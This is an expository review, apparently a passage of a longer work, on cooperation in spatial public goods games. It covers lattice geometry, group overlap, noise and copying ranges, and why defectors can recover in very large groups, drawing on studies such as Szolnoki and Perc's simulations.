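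This explanation is incomplete, because on a straight edge a cooperator needs a lower r to out-earn the opposite defector when only focal groups count. The cooperator's focal group has four contributors and the defector's has one, so the cooperator is ahead above r = 5/3, compared with 25/11 when payoffs accumulate over all five groups. The threshold at corners is also lower with focal groups alone, at 2.5 compared with 3.13. Accumulated payoffs help the most exposed cooperators. At r = 4, a cooperator sticking out from a straight edge trails the defectors beside it by 1 if only the focal group counts, but by an average of 0.52 per game over all five groups.

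When two-dimensional lattices are compared by r/G, those with more neighbours per player have more cooperation, with both kinds of payoff. Flores and colleagues explain this by counting the local arrangements that give a cooperator the lead it needs over a defector. More neighbours allow more of these arrangements, so clusters can survive in more shapes. The cubic and four-dimensional lattices did not follow this pattern with either payoff, so Flores and colleagues conclude that an extra dimension changes more than the number of neighbours.

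Part of the ranking could come from noise, because Flores and colleagues used the same K on every lattice instead of adjusting it to group size. But the ranking also appeared when players counted only one game, so noise probably doesn't explain all of it.

Of the two lattices with groups of five, the kagome lattice had more cooperators when only the focal group counted, and the square lattice had more with accumulated payoffs. Linked players always have a neighbour in common on the kagome lattice but never on the square lattice. Common neighbours help a cluster when payoffs come only from the nearest four players. With accumulated payoffs, cooperators on the square lattice also get support from their diagonal neighbours, and a random start with half the players cooperating produces enough large clusters for that support to make a difference.

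Flores and colleagues also reduced the noise to K = 0.001 in the focal-group version, and there the ranking failed. The level of cooperation changed only at r/G = 1/2 and r/G = 1, and what happened between these values depended on the lattice:

- With Moore neighbourhoods and on the triangular lattice, clusters grew while lines of defectors cut into them, so both strategies survived. The kagome lattice behaved similarly.
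- On the honeycomb lattice, clusters could neither grow nor shrink. The only cooperators left were those in clusters that had formed by chance at the start.
- On the square lattice with von Neumann neighbourhoods, defectors took sites more often than cooperators did, and cooperation died out.

Groups of four therefore kept some cooperators under conditions in which groups of five on the square lattice lost them all.

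### Overlap on its own

Lattices differ in number of neighbours, group size and group overlap all at once. In *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) separated overlap from the other two by studying general networks of groups, in which every player belongs to k groups and every group has g members. Their measure of overlap, C, ranges from 1/g, when any two groups that meet share only one player, to 1, when they share all their members.

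They calculated the fixation threshold under weak selection for several copying rules. Under the rule that favoured cooperation most, a player first chooses one of its groups, preferring groups whose members do well on average, and then copies a random member of that group. In a large population, their formula for the per-capita return at the threshold reduces to

(1/g) / [1/k + (1 − 1/k)·C].

If every player belongs to five groups of five and the groups overlap as little as possible, the threshold is 0.56. Groups on a square lattice overlap more (C = 0.36), which lowers the threshold to 0.41. The derivation ignores correlations between neighbours' strategies, but simulations agreed closely with its predictions.

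Overlap had no such effect when players compared payoffs with one random member of a random group. The threshold was then slightly above 1 in any network where all players belong to the same number of groups and all groups are the same size. Overlapping groups raise the payoffs of cooperators who are close together, but under weak selection this helps only if the copying rule depends on how well a whole group is doing.

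### Noise and indirect links

Under stronger selection, shared groups also change how noise affects cooperation. As background, *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, by Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, examines how large b can be before cooperators die out in the two-player game, where b is a defector's payoff against a cooperator. The study used the payoffs from Nowak and May's game, and players had four neighbours and followed the Fermi rule.

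On the square lattice, cooperators withstood the greatest temptation, b, at a moderate noise of about K = 0.32. As noise approached zero, the highest b they could withstand fell to 1, where there is no temptation to defect. On the kagome lattice, cooperators did best at zero noise, where they survived up to b = 1.5, and this limit fell steadily as noise increased.

Szabó and colleagues traced the difference to triangles, meaning sets of three players who are all neighbours of one another. The square lattice has none, while on the kagome lattice they form a connected web across the population. A third lattice showed that triangles alone do not produce the difference. It consisted of sets of four players, all linked to one another, and each player also had one link to a different set. By the usual measure this lattice has more triangles than the kagome lattice, but the triangles in each set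 are isolated from those in other sets, and cooperators fared almost exactly as they did on the square lattice.

Szolnoki and colleagues found that some noise also helped cooperators who played the public goods game in pairs on the square lattice. Their survival threshold for r/G was lowest at moderate noise and returned to r = G when noise was very low or very high. In groups of five, the threshold instead fell continuously as noise decreased.

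They attribute this to the indirect links that shared groups create. The neighbours above and to the right of a player are not linked to each other, so when the game is played in pairs, neither affects the other's payoff. In the group game, both belong to the group centred on that player, so a contribution by one raises the income of the other. In terms of payoffs, the three players form a triangle. The weights support this, because a diagonal neighbour counts for 2, the same as an adjacent one.

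If this is right, groups should change the effect of noise only on networks that lack triangles. Szolnoki and colleagues found the same change on the honeycomb lattice when they switched from pairs to groups of four, and also on random networks in which everyone has four neighbours. On the triangular lattice, low noise was already best with pairs, and switching to groups of seven only moved the thresholds.

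A later result also supports this explanation. In *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, players on a square lattice also played in groups of five but counted only the payoff from their focal group, so unlinked players no longer affected each other's payoffs. Moderate noise again helped cooperators, whose survival threshold was lowest at K of about 0.25. On the triangular lattice, low noise remained best. Group play alone therefore does not remove the benefit of moderate noise on the square lattice, and Perc and colleagues' claim that the lowest noise is best for group games on any type of network is too broad. It holds for the lattices they review, where players add up the payoffs from all their groups.

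When only the focal group counts, noise can help cooperators, apparently because it gives them a chance in comparisons they would otherwise narrowly lose and hardly affects those they win clearly. At r = 4.5, for example, the cooperator at the end of an incomplete row of cooperators along a straight edge has three contributors in its focal group and earns 1.7, while the defector next to it has two and earns 1.8. Without noise, the cooperator always loses this comparison. With K = 0.25, the cooperator copies the defector with probability 0.60, and the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.40. A defector opposite a complete straight edge earns 1.7 less than the cooperator it faces and still copies it more than 99 per cent of the time.

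One result from Takiguchi and Nemoto's random networks doesn't fit this explanation. When players counted only the focal group, cooperators survived at the lowest r when there was no noise. With very few triangles and no indirect links, moderate noise should have been best. Connected triangles and shared groups can explain why low noise helps on the lattices above, but cooperators can evidently do well at low noise without them.

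### Easier to survive, harder to take over

Szolnoki and colleagues found that cooperators survived at a lower r/G in groups of five than in pairs, but needed a higher r/G to eliminate defectors. A simple account of protection can't explain the second result. In the benchmark case from *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, cooperators survive above r/G = 0.75 but eliminate defectors only above 1.10, when each contributed unit returns more than one unit to the contributor.

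The weighted neighbourhood explains both thresholds. Near the survival threshold, most players are defectors and the remaining cooperators form compact clusters. Wide overlaps between groups give cooperators at the edge of a cluster income from cooperators further inside, and few defectors can reach that income. Near full cooperation, the few remaining defectors have cooperators on nearly every site of their weighted neighbourhood. A lone defector inside a cluster benefits from 20 contributions across its five games and earns more than the cooperators next to it until r reaches 25/3. Noise can remove such a defector at a lower r, because its neighbours sometimes pass on their strategy despite earning less. This is how defectors can disappear at r = 5.49 in the benchmark case.

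## Groups of up to 445 players

On a straight edge, cooperators in larger groups can hold their position at a lower per-capita return (r/G), as long as the cluster behind them is big enough. Groups of nine are too small to show how far this return can fall. Szolnoki and Perc simulated groups of 5 to 445 players on the square lattice and measured the survival threshold for each size. Cooperators in very large groups survived at a much lower r/G than those in groups of five, but how much lower depended on whom players could copy.

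### Three ranges of copying

In the largest version, each player adds up its income from 445 games, each with 445 members. The noise K was always a tenth of the group size, so it rose from 0.5 in groups of five to 44.5 in groups of 445. At every group size, a player therefore has a 0.73 probability of copying a donor who averaged 0.1 more per game.

Szolnoki and Perc ran the simulations with three sets of strategy donors, the players whom a player could copy: only the four nearest neighbours, anyone in the player's focal group, or anyone who shared at least one group with the player. The table shows how many possible donors each player has. For groups of 45 or more, the last column assumes that groups are compact and roughly round.

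| Group size G | Nearest neighbours | Focal group | All shared groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 45 | 4 | 44 | 156 |
| 301 | 4 | 300 | about 1,150 |
| 445 | 4 | 444 | about 1,700 |

The range over which players choose donors determines how far from its source a copied strategy can appear. A wider range doesn't make copying more frequent, because each player picks one donor at a time, so every player is still picked as a donor once per Monte Carlo step on average.

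### How far the threshold fell

With all three sets, the survival threshold r_c/G fell as groups grew and showed no sign of returning to the well-mixed value of 1. It fell furthest when players copied only their nearest neighbours and least when they could copy anyone from their shared groups.

In Szolnoki and Perc's examples with donors from the focal group, cooperators died out in groups of five at r/G = 0.74 and in groups of 301 at r/G = 0.24. Szolnoki and Perc describe these values as almost equally far from their respective thresholds. In the benchmark case from *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, the threshold for groups of five is r = 3.74, or r/G = 0.748, so the threshold for groups of 301 is probably only a little above 0.24. With donors from all shared groups, cooperators died out in groups of 445 even at r/G = 0.6. Letting players copy from further away therefore removed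 much of the advantage that cooperators gained from larger groups.

In a group of 301, a per-capita return of 0.24 means that r is about 72. For the two examples with focal-group donors, the next table compares the effect of one contributed unit.

| | G = 5, r/G = 0.74 | G = 301, r/G = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy factor r | 3.7 | 72.2 |
| Contributor's net cost | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Total gain to the other members | 2.96 | 72 |
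| Gain to the others per unit of net cost | 11.4 | 94.7 |
| Each player's payoff per game if all contribute | 2.7 | 71.2 |

Cooperators in the larger groups could bear almost three times the net cost, but each contribution also brought the other members 24 times as much. Cooperation was much harder to sustain in groups of 301 when measured by r or by the gain to others per unit of net cost. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that cooperation can survive even when large-scale collaboration brings relatively modest benefits. This is true of the benefit each member receives from one contribution but misleading about the total, because a project that returns less than 72 times what people put into it would fail in these groups.

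The result therefore applies to goods like the uncrowded bridge discussed earlier, and not to a fixed return that more people have to share.

The simulated threshold also fell much less than the threshold for a straight edge. In compact groups of 301, a cooperator on such an edge earns more than the defector opposite once r/G exceeds about 0.06, but cooperators still died out at about four times that value. In groups of five, the edge threshold is 0.45, and cooperators still died out at 0.74. Something other than the payoffs along a straight edge must therefore limit cooperators in large groups. Szolnoki and Perc attribute the limit mainly to defectors who become very successful once they are rare and then spread again.

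Large groups can tolerate a few defectors, and Szolnoki and Perc report that the range of r/G in which cooperators and defectors coexist widens as groups grow. A lower survival threshold for cooperators therefore doesn't imply that defectors disappear more easily.

### Counting only the focal group

In a second experiment, players received payoffs only from the group centred on them. The noise stayed at K = 0.1 because each payoff now came from a single game. For small groups, the survival threshold was about r/G = 0.915. This agrees well with the threshold of r = 4.526 (r/G = 0.905) that Szabó and Hauert found for groups of five, also with focal-group payoffs and K = 0.1.

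The clearest change came when players could copy anyone who shared a group with them. The threshold had fallen steadily as groups grew, but now it reached a minimum at an intermediate size and then rose. Even in the largest groups, it stayed below the 0.915 found in the smallest.

In this version, players copy others from a wider area than the one their payoffs come from. If groups of 445 are compact, a player's entire payoff comes from players within about 11 sites, but it can copy players about 22 sites away. A player that far away may have earned its payoff in surroundings that have almost nothing in common with the copier's own.

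### Earning from people one does not copy

Szolnoki and Perc conclude from the two experiments that large groups help cooperation most when players earn from some people whom they cannot copy. Players meet this condition most fully when they copy only their nearest neighbours but collect payoffs from all G groups. In groups of 445, a player then earns from about 1,700 people and can copy four of them.

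The geometry of clusters may explain why this combination works. If strategies pass only between adjacent players, the boundary between cooperators and defectors moves one site at a time and clusters stay compact. Wide groups bring cooperators on the boundary income from deep inside the cluster. A new cooperator appears next to existing ones, so it receives much of the same support.

When players can copy others far away, a defector far from any cluster can imitate a successful cooperator and end up alone among defectors, where cooperating is a disadvantage. A cooperator in the middle of a cluster can also imitate a distant defector and exploit the cluster from inside. Both kinds of copying break up the arrangement that made cooperation advantageous.

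The condition explains how much large groups help better than it explains whether they help at all. When both payoffs and donors come from all G groups, players earn from exactly the people they can copy. The threshold still fell with group size in that case, but by less.

In the usual model of the public goods game with von Neumann neighbourhoods, a player already earns from more people (12) than they copy (four). *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* points out that this difference is usually an unstated assumption, and that in most models of two-player games, players earn from and copy the same people. Comparisons between the two kinds of game can therefore mix the effect of playing in groups with the effect of earning from people one doesn't copy.

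### The opposite result for games between pairs

Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, studied the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c for each partner, and each partner receives a benefit b. In their model, one network determines who plays with whom, and a second determines who can copy whom. They concluded that cooperation is harder when the two networks differ.

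Suppose that each player has h partners and d possible donors, and that l people are both. At each step, a randomly chosen player gives up its strategy, and its donors compete to replace it, with better chances for those who earned more. When payoffs only slightly affect this competition, a lone cooperator's strategy has a better chance of taking over than chance alone would give it if

b/c > h·d / l.

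If the two networks are identical, h, d and l all equal the number of neighbours k, and the condition becomes b/c > k. If each player has six partners who are also its only donors, the benefit must be more than six times the cost. If each player has six partners and eight donors, and four players are both, the benefit must be more than 12 times the cost. If nobody is both, no benefit is large enough to meet the condition.

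Under the rule, swapping the numbers of partners and donors doesn't change the required b/c. For example, if two people are both partners and donors, b/c must be above 16 with either eight partners and four donors or four partners and eight donors. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the predictions with simulations on random networks of 100 and 500 players. The results agreed closely, although these small populations needed a slightly higher b/c than predicted. The discrepancy shrank as the population grew.

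The rule follows from how copying makes players alike. A player and one of its donors may hold the same strategy because both got it from a common source. In this calculation, a partner with no copying link to the player is no more likely to be a cooperator than anyone else in the population. The benefits a cooperator gives such partners go to cooperators and defectors indiscriminately, so they do not help cooperation spread.

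### Why the two results differ

Szolnoki and Perc present the difference between their finding and this one as a difference between group games and two-player games. But when each contribution adds the same amount to the pot, a group game has the same payoffs as a set of two-player games. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) make this point about linear games in general in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*. The weighted neighbourhoods in the previous section are an example, because each nearby cooperator adds a fixed amount to a player's income whatever the others do. Playing in groups therefore can't by itself explain the difference between the findings.

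The equivalence allows a direct comparison. When only the focal group counts, each cooperating neighbour adds r/G to a player's income, and contributing has a net cost of 1 − r/G. Putting these values into the rule from Ohtsuki and colleagues gives

r/G > d / (d + l).

If players copy only people they earn from, then l = d and the threshold is 1/2 for every group size. If they copy people from all shared groups, the threshold is 0.75 for groups of five, where a player has 12 donors and earns from four of them, and about 0.79 for groups of 445. The rule is therefore consistent with Szolnoki and Perc's conclusion that copying people one doesn't earn from harms cooperation. Unlike their results, it predicts no gain from larger groups or from copying only some of the people one earns from.

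A likely reason is that partners who are not donors are nearby on the lattice, whereas in the random networks they can be anywhere in the population. Two players ten sites apart on the lattice may be unable to copy each other but still belong to the same cluster, because one strategy has spread between them from neighbour to neighbour. A contribution that reaches such a partner is therefore still likely to benefit a cooperator.

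The two papers also differ in the strength of selection. Ohtsuki and colleagues assumed that payoffs barely influence copying, while Szolnoki and Perc gave payoffs a strong influence, which allows compact clusters to persist. Comparing the two papers doesn't separate the effect of selection strength from the effect of geography.

*Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices* (Hauert and Szabó, 2025) confirms, for a two-player game, that cooperation can survive on a lattice even when players never copy those they play with. Players on a square lattice played the donation game with their four nearest neighbours but copied only their four diagonal neighbours. If the sites are coloured like a chessboard, every game is between a black site and a white site, while copying takes place only within one colour. Diagonal neighbours still have two partners in common.

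The rule from Ohtsuki and colleagues allows no cooperation in this arrangement. But in simulations with the Fermi rule at K = 0.5, cooperators survived when the cost was below about 4.1 per cent of the benefit. Below about 0.7 per cent, the two colours developed different levels of cooperation, so on average one half of the population exploited the other. Below about 0.2 per cent, the usual outcome was full cooperation on one colour and full defection on the other.

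These simulations show that some cooperation can survive without any overlap, but they don't show that separation is an advantage. Hauert and Szabó regard full overlap as the best case for cooperation in such games.

Other studies of two-player games disagree about partial separation. In *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperation collapsed when players' interaction and copying radii differed by one or more. When players copied from further away than they played, successful defectors outside their games seemed to tempt cooperators to defect. When they played with partners further away than they copied, too many defectors could exploit them. The second result is the opposite of what Szolnoki and Perc found. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) kept players' game partners fixed,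 varied whom they could copy, and reported that a difference between the two groups could help cooperation.

### Wide neighbourhoods in two-player games

Experience with two-player games also led researchers to expect that a lattice with wide neighbourhoods would behave like a well-mixed population. *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2008) compared players with 4, 8 and 24 neighbours on the square lattice, where the 24 neighbours were the rest of a five-by-five block around the player. Players copied a random neighbour under the Fermi rule, so a wider neighbourhood gave them more players to copy as well as more to play against.

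Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned b = 1.05 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. At a noise of K = 0.1, with payoffs averaged over neighbours, cooperation was most common with eight neighbours and died out with 24. Szabó and Szolnoki suggest that cooperation did well with eight neighbours because that network has overlapping triangles, and died out with 24 because the system approached well-mixed behaviour.

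A straight edge shows why widening the neighbourhood has a different effect here than in the public goods game at constant r/G.

| Neighbours | Edge cooperator's cooperating neighbours | Adjacent defector's cooperating neighbours | Cooperator's lead in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 24 | 14 | 10 | 0.15 |

In the averaged two-player game, the cooperator still has more cooperating neighbours than the defector, but the difference becomes a smaller share of all its neighbours as the neighbourhood widens, so its lead in average payoff shrinks. In the public goods game at r/G = 0.5, the equivalent lead per game grows from 0.5 in groups of nine to 1.5 in groups of 25, because each additional contributor is worth the same r/G to a player whatever the size of the group.

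Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from what researchers hold constant. In the donation game, b/c is the total gain to others divided by the cooperator's total cost. Under the rule b/c > k, this ratio has to rise as players have more neighbours. In the examples from Szolnoki and Perc, the same ratio rose from about 11 in groups of five to about 95 in groups of 301. By this measure, larger neighbourhoods make cooperation harder in both kinds of game.

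Cooperation can survive in a wide neighbourhood even in two-player games. Szabó and Szolnoki also divided the players into two types, one of which was less successful at passing on its strategy. With 24 neighbours and b = 1.05, cooperators could survive if a suitable minority of players was much more influential than the rest, but a two-to-one ratio of influence was too small. Influential defectors lose income when their many neighbours imitate them, while influential cooperators gain, and this effect is greatest in large neighbourhoods.

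### Why 445 players are still few

A group of 445 is large compared with most groups in this literature, but small compared with the lattice. The smallest lattice on which Szolnoki and Perc measured thresholds has 160,000 sites, so one group covers 0.28 per cent of it, and all the groups one player belongs to cover about 1 per cent in total. The lattice has ample room for separate clusters, most pairs of players never meet in any game, and a contribution still benefits one area without harming any other.

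This has to change as groups approach the size of the population. If each group covers the whole lattice, position makes no difference and every defector earns 1 more per game than every cooperator. With K/G = 0.1, a defector copies a cooperator with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while a cooperator copies a defector almost every time. Cooperators die out however large r is, a worse outcome for them than in a well-mixed population with independently drawn groups.

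The straight-edge calculation gives an idea of where the trend could reverse. Let the lattice be L sites wide, let each group be a block s sites wide, and let cooperators fill half the lattice in a straight band. As long as s is no more than L/2, an edge cooperator earns more than the adjacent defector if r/G exceeds 1/s. For wider groups, the condition becomes

r/G > 1/(L − s).

This happens because the edges of the lattice are joined. Once groups are wider than half the lattice, they reach around to the other side of the band, and the defector begins to benefit from cooperators there.

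On a lattice 400 sites wide, the required r/G falls until groups are about 200 sites wide and contain about 40,000 players, a quarter of the population. It then rises, reaching 1 when groups are 399 sites wide, and at 400 no finite value is enough. These values are for the arrangement most favourable to cooperators, and the simulated threshold could start rising at much smaller group sizes. They show that a threshold can keep falling up to groups of 445 players and still rise when groups cover most of the population. The belief that very large groups remove the benefit of space is correct for groups of that size.

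### Later evidence

Later studies relevant to this result vary group size much less. Flores and colleagues compared lattices using groups of up to nine players. Within that range, their results for two-dimensional lattices agree with those of Szolnoki and Perc.

Takiguchi and Nemoto simulated only groups of five, but some of their formulas for random networks with focal-group payoffs apply to any group size. At a boundary, a cooperator has at least one defecting neighbour, and a defector has at least one cooperating neighbour. The best case for cooperators is when each has exactly one, and comparing the payoffs in that case shows that cooperators cannot survive unless r/G exceeds 1/(G − 2). This limit is 0.33 for groups of five and 0.003 for groups of 301, so the threshold could be much lower in larger groups, but the formula doesn't show that it is.

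Takiguchi and Nemoto find that at very high noise the threshold is r = G for every group size, so any advantage of large groups on these networks must disappear when payoffs hardly influence copying. Szolnoki and Perc describe their result as robust to the level of noise, but if the same applies on the lattice, that robustness must fail when noise is high enough.

Sheng and colleagues separated group size from overlap. They calculated when weak selection favours cooperation if every player belongs to k groups, and examined groups of two and three in detail. For the linear public goods game, the thresholds in r are 2k/(k + 1) and 3k/(k + 1), respectively. They conclude that the dilemma is more severe in larger groups, but dividing each threshold by group size gives k/(k + 1) in both cases. Their general rule for the donation game gives the same value for groups of any size.

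Group size alone thus does not change the required r/G in this model, but belonging to more groups raises it towards 1. On the square lattice, players belong to more groups when groups are larger, so larger groups would bring no advantage if they did not overlap so heavily. This supports the explanation that cooperators gain from sharing many of their groups with the same nearby players.

*Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* varied the ranges of playing and copying separately on regular, random and highly unequal networks. When players interacted only with direct neighbours in the public goods game, widening the range of copying at first reduced cooperation, as it did for Szolnoki and Perc. With still wider copying, cooperation recovered or at least stopped falling under two of the three copying rules. When players interacted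 beyond their direct neighbours, cooperation did not spread. If r was fixed, this would be expected, because the per-capita return falls as groups grow, but if r/G stayed the same, it would contradict the lattice results.

Punishment can reverse the advantage of copying locally. In *Cooperation in spatial public good games depends on the locality effects*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) let players punish others as well as contribute. Cooperation was most robust when games and punishment were local but players could copy anyone in the population. The advantage of local copying in games with only cooperators and defectors may therefore not hold when players have other ways to deal with those who don't contribute.

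## How defectors recover in large groups

In groups of 301, cooperators died out even when the per-capita return (r/G) was about four times what they would need to hold a straight edge. To find out why, Szolnoki and Perc followed the population over time at values of r/G too low for cooperators to survive. They started from prepared arrangements of players rather than random ones, which made it easier to see how each strategy spreads. They kept the noise at K/G = 0.1.

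| Record | Group size G | r/G | Possible donors | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 5 | 0.74 | focal group | 200 × 200 |
| Snapshots | 301 | 0.24 | focal group | 200 × 200 |
| Time course, average of 50 runs | 5 | 0.7 | all shared groups | 800 × 800 |
| Time course, average of 50 runs | 445 | 0.6 | all shared groups | 800 × 800 |

Cooperators disappeared in all four cases. In groups of five, their share fell steadily to zero. In groups of 445, it first rose considerably as cooperators took over the defectors' territory, but then the few remaining defectors spread until no cooperators were left. A better return can't explain the early rise, because r/G was lower in the larger groups.

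The snapshots show the same contrast in space. In groups of five, defectors advanced along a moving front. In groups of 301, clusters of cooperators easily beat the defectors at first, despite the low return, but the surviving defectors then invaded the clusters. The last snapshot for these groups was taken after 400 Monte Carlo steps, so the reversal apparently took only a few hundred steps.

### What a lone defector earns

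The payoff rules alone, without any simulation, show why a few defectors can be so dangerous. Imagine a single defector on a lattice of cooperators. It plays G games with G − 1 contributors in each, and earns r(G − 1) in total. A cooperator too far away to share a group with it has G contributors in every game but pays G units, so it earns rG − G. The defector's lead is

r(G − 1) − (rG − G) = G − r.

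Under the Fermi rule, the odds that a poorer player copies a richer one depend only on the size of the richer player's payoff lead relative to the noise K. A lead of 1K makes the odds about 2.7 to 1, and each further K multiplies them by 2.7. With K = G/10, the lone defector's lead is 10(1 − r/G) times K. At r/G = 0.24 this is 7.6K, or odds of about 2,000 to 1, so a distant cooperator that compares itself with the defector is almost certain to copy it.

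The next table compares this lead with the cooperators' lead along a straight edge. For the large groups, it uses 17-by-17 blocks of sites, which hold 289 players, close to the group size of 301.

| Lead, in multiples of K | G = 5, r/G = 0.74 | G = 289, r/G = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator on a straight edge over the defector opposite | 6.3 | 30.8 |
| Lone defector over a distant cooperator | 2.6 | 7.6 |
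| Lone defector over the cooperator next to it | 5.6 | 9.9 |

Large groups greatly strengthen the edge, which is why cooperators can advance at such a low return, but they don't make a lone defector less profitable. At a fixed r/G, its lead over a distant cooperator, measured in units of K, is the same for any group size. That lead grows as r/G falls, so it is larger at the low r/G where large groups are supposed to help.

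### Large domains and small patches

Between a straight edge and a lone defector there must be a size at which the advantage changes sides. Take a square patch of m by m defectors among cooperators, with groups that are blocks of s by s sites and m no larger than s. Compare a defector on the border of the patch with the cooperator beside it. The cooperator's games contain m × R more contributions in total, where R is the sum of s − d over the rows of the patch and d is each row's distance from the two players. The cooperator therefore earns more if

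(r/G) × m × R > G.

With s = 17 and r/G = 0.24, a 9 by 9 patch of defectors is slightly too small for the cooperator to be ahead. Even in the middle of a side, where the cooperator does best, the extra contributions are worth 287, less than the 289 the cooperator contributes. With a 10 by 10 patch, the cooperator is ahead even at the corners, where the extra contributions are worth 300. In groups of five at r/G = 0.74, the same change happens between 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 patches.

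The same condition applies to a patch of cooperators surrounded by defectors. A 9 by 9 patch loses along its whole border, while a 10 by 10 patch gains. Wide groups therefore favour cooperators where both strategies occupy large areas and favour defectors where either strategy occupies only a small one.

This explains why defectors first decline and then recover. A defector deep inside a large domain of defectors earns nothing, because no contributor belongs to any of its groups, and it will copy any cooperator within reach. As cooperators spread and the domain shrinks, more of them come within range of the remaining defectors, whose incomes rise as a result. This agrees with Szolnoki and Perc's explanation.

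### Why copying at a distance matters

A successful defector normally harms itself, because the neighbours who copy it stop contributing to its games. Its loss depends on where those neighbours are. For blocks of 21 by 21 sites, which are close in size to groups of 445, and r/G = 0.6, a lone defector earns 4.0K more than a distant cooperator.

| Who copies the defector | Groups shared with the defector | Income the defector loses |
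|---|---|---|
| A nearest neighbour | 420 | 5.7K |
| A random member of its focal group | 248 on average | 3.4K |
| A random member of all its shared groups | 116 on average | 1.6K |

The defector earns less than a distant cooperator once a nearest neighbour has copied it. If the imitator can be any player who shares a group with the defector, the defector usually keeps more than half its lead, and the imitator begins exploiting other cooperators some distance away. Scattering also protects defectors as they become more common. If they are spread evenly, every player's games lose the same number of contributions, and each defector still earns G − r more than a cooperator, as in a well-mixed population.

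When players copy only their four nearest neighbours, defectors can't scatter in this way. A lone defector still out-earns the cooperators beside it, so its patch grows, but new defectors appear only at the border. In the example with r/G = 0.24, the cooperators at the border begin to out-earn the defectors once the patch is about ten sites across. Defectors would then persist in patches without taking over. This fits the finding that the survival threshold fell furthest with nearest-neighbour copying.

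But Szolnoki and Perc's evidence does not fully support their claim that recovering defectors limit how much large groups can promote cooperation. Both of their records of the reversal come from simulations with long-distance copying, and they published no time course for nearest-neighbour copying. The claim is therefore well supported for two of their three sets of donors. With nearest-neighbour copying, uneven edges may set the limit instead.

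Wider copying does not always favour defectors either. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which each player on a 200 × 200 lattice had four partners. Cooperation increased greatly when players could also copy their next-nearest neighbours. With still wider copying and one player updating at a time, cooperation increased only when the cost of cooperating was within a small, low range, and when players could copy anyone in the population, cooperators died out whatever the cost. Widening copying moderately can evidently help cooperators more than it hurts them when income comes from only four partners.

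### The usual order of events

In most lattice simulations, cooperators, rather than defectors, nearly disappear and then recover. Perc and Wang (2010) recorded this in *Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* for players who tended to copy their more successful neighbours. Defectors did so well at first that the share of cooperators fell from a half to between 20 and 30 per cent. By then the defectors had few cooperators left to exploit, and the remaining clusters of cooperators grew until they had made up their losses. The recovery was often stronger after a deeper fall. In the version most favourable to cooperators, they ended at 87 per cent of the population, compared with 18 per cent when players picked a neighbour at random.

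Other work on two-player games describes the same sequence. *Insight into the so called spatial reciprocity* divides a typical run into an "enduring" period, when cooperators try to withstand the defectors' invasion, and an "expanding" period, when the surviving clusters grow. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperators began as half the population and almost vanished within three generations, but a few small clusters then grew into large domains separated only by thin borders of defectors. Starting with fewer cooperators led to more of them in the end, but also raised the risk that they would die out in the first generations.

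Surviving cooperators need to be close together to recover because their payoffs come from one another, while surviving defectors need to be spread out because each one lowers the payoffs of other defectors nearby.

Szolnoki and Perc cite their earlier review, *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009), for the usual outcome, in which defectors suffer from their own success. The review describes several models where this happens. In one, players gain influence with age and start again from zero when they change strategy. A neighbour who copies an old, influential defector becomes a new defector with no influence, and the two earn nothing from each other. A nearby cooperator can then win the site back, so the defectors' advance stalls. Influential defectors who move around the lattice escape this by leaving their imitators behind. In large groups, copying at a distance gives defectors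 a similar escape without movement.

### Related results since 2011

No later study appears to have repeated these time courses with groups of several hundred. In their summary of earlier research on group size, Flores and colleagues write that larger groups stop being beneficial once interactions reach far enough to produce a well-mixed outcome. That doesn't match Szolnoki and Perc's thresholds, which never reached the well-mixed value.

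In low-noise simulations by Flores and colleagues, lines of defectors cut into growing clusters of cooperators. In groups of nine, these defectors survived at r/G = 0.98 without overrunning the cluster, and died out at r/G = 1.01.

Takiguchi and Nemoto found an effect closer to the lone-defector effect in their random networks, where a player's payoff comes only from its focal group. Suppose there is no noise, groups have five members and r = 6. A lone defector earns 4.8 and each cooperator next to it earns 3.8, so one of them copies it. The two defectors now earn 3.6 each, less than the 3.8 of the cooperators around them, and one of the two switches back. The cluster therefore alternates between one and two defectors. Because either defector may switch back, the cluster moves across the network.

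Defectors in this model never recover their numbers, however much a lone defector earns. Its imitator is always a direct neighbour, and a single imitator is enough to leave both defectors earning less than the cooperators beside them. In the large groups on the lattice, however, patches of defectors can grow much larger before they earn less than neighbouring cooperators, and distant imitators start new patches.

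### What short runs and small lattices can hide

Researchers who stop a simulation of large groups too early would conclude that cooperation had succeeded when it was about to collapse. The share of cooperators levels off briefly at its peak, so a flat curve doesn't reliably show that the simulation has run long enough.

Small lattices can produce the opposite error. Few defectors remain at the turning point. If chance removes them all, the run ends in full cooperation, even though a larger population would have ended in full defection. Suppose, for example, that one player in 100,000 is a defector who survives the cooperators' advance, and that these survivals are independent.

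| Lattice | Players | Expected surviving defectors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 400 × 400 | 160,000 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 800 × 800 | 640,000 | 6.4 | 0.2% |

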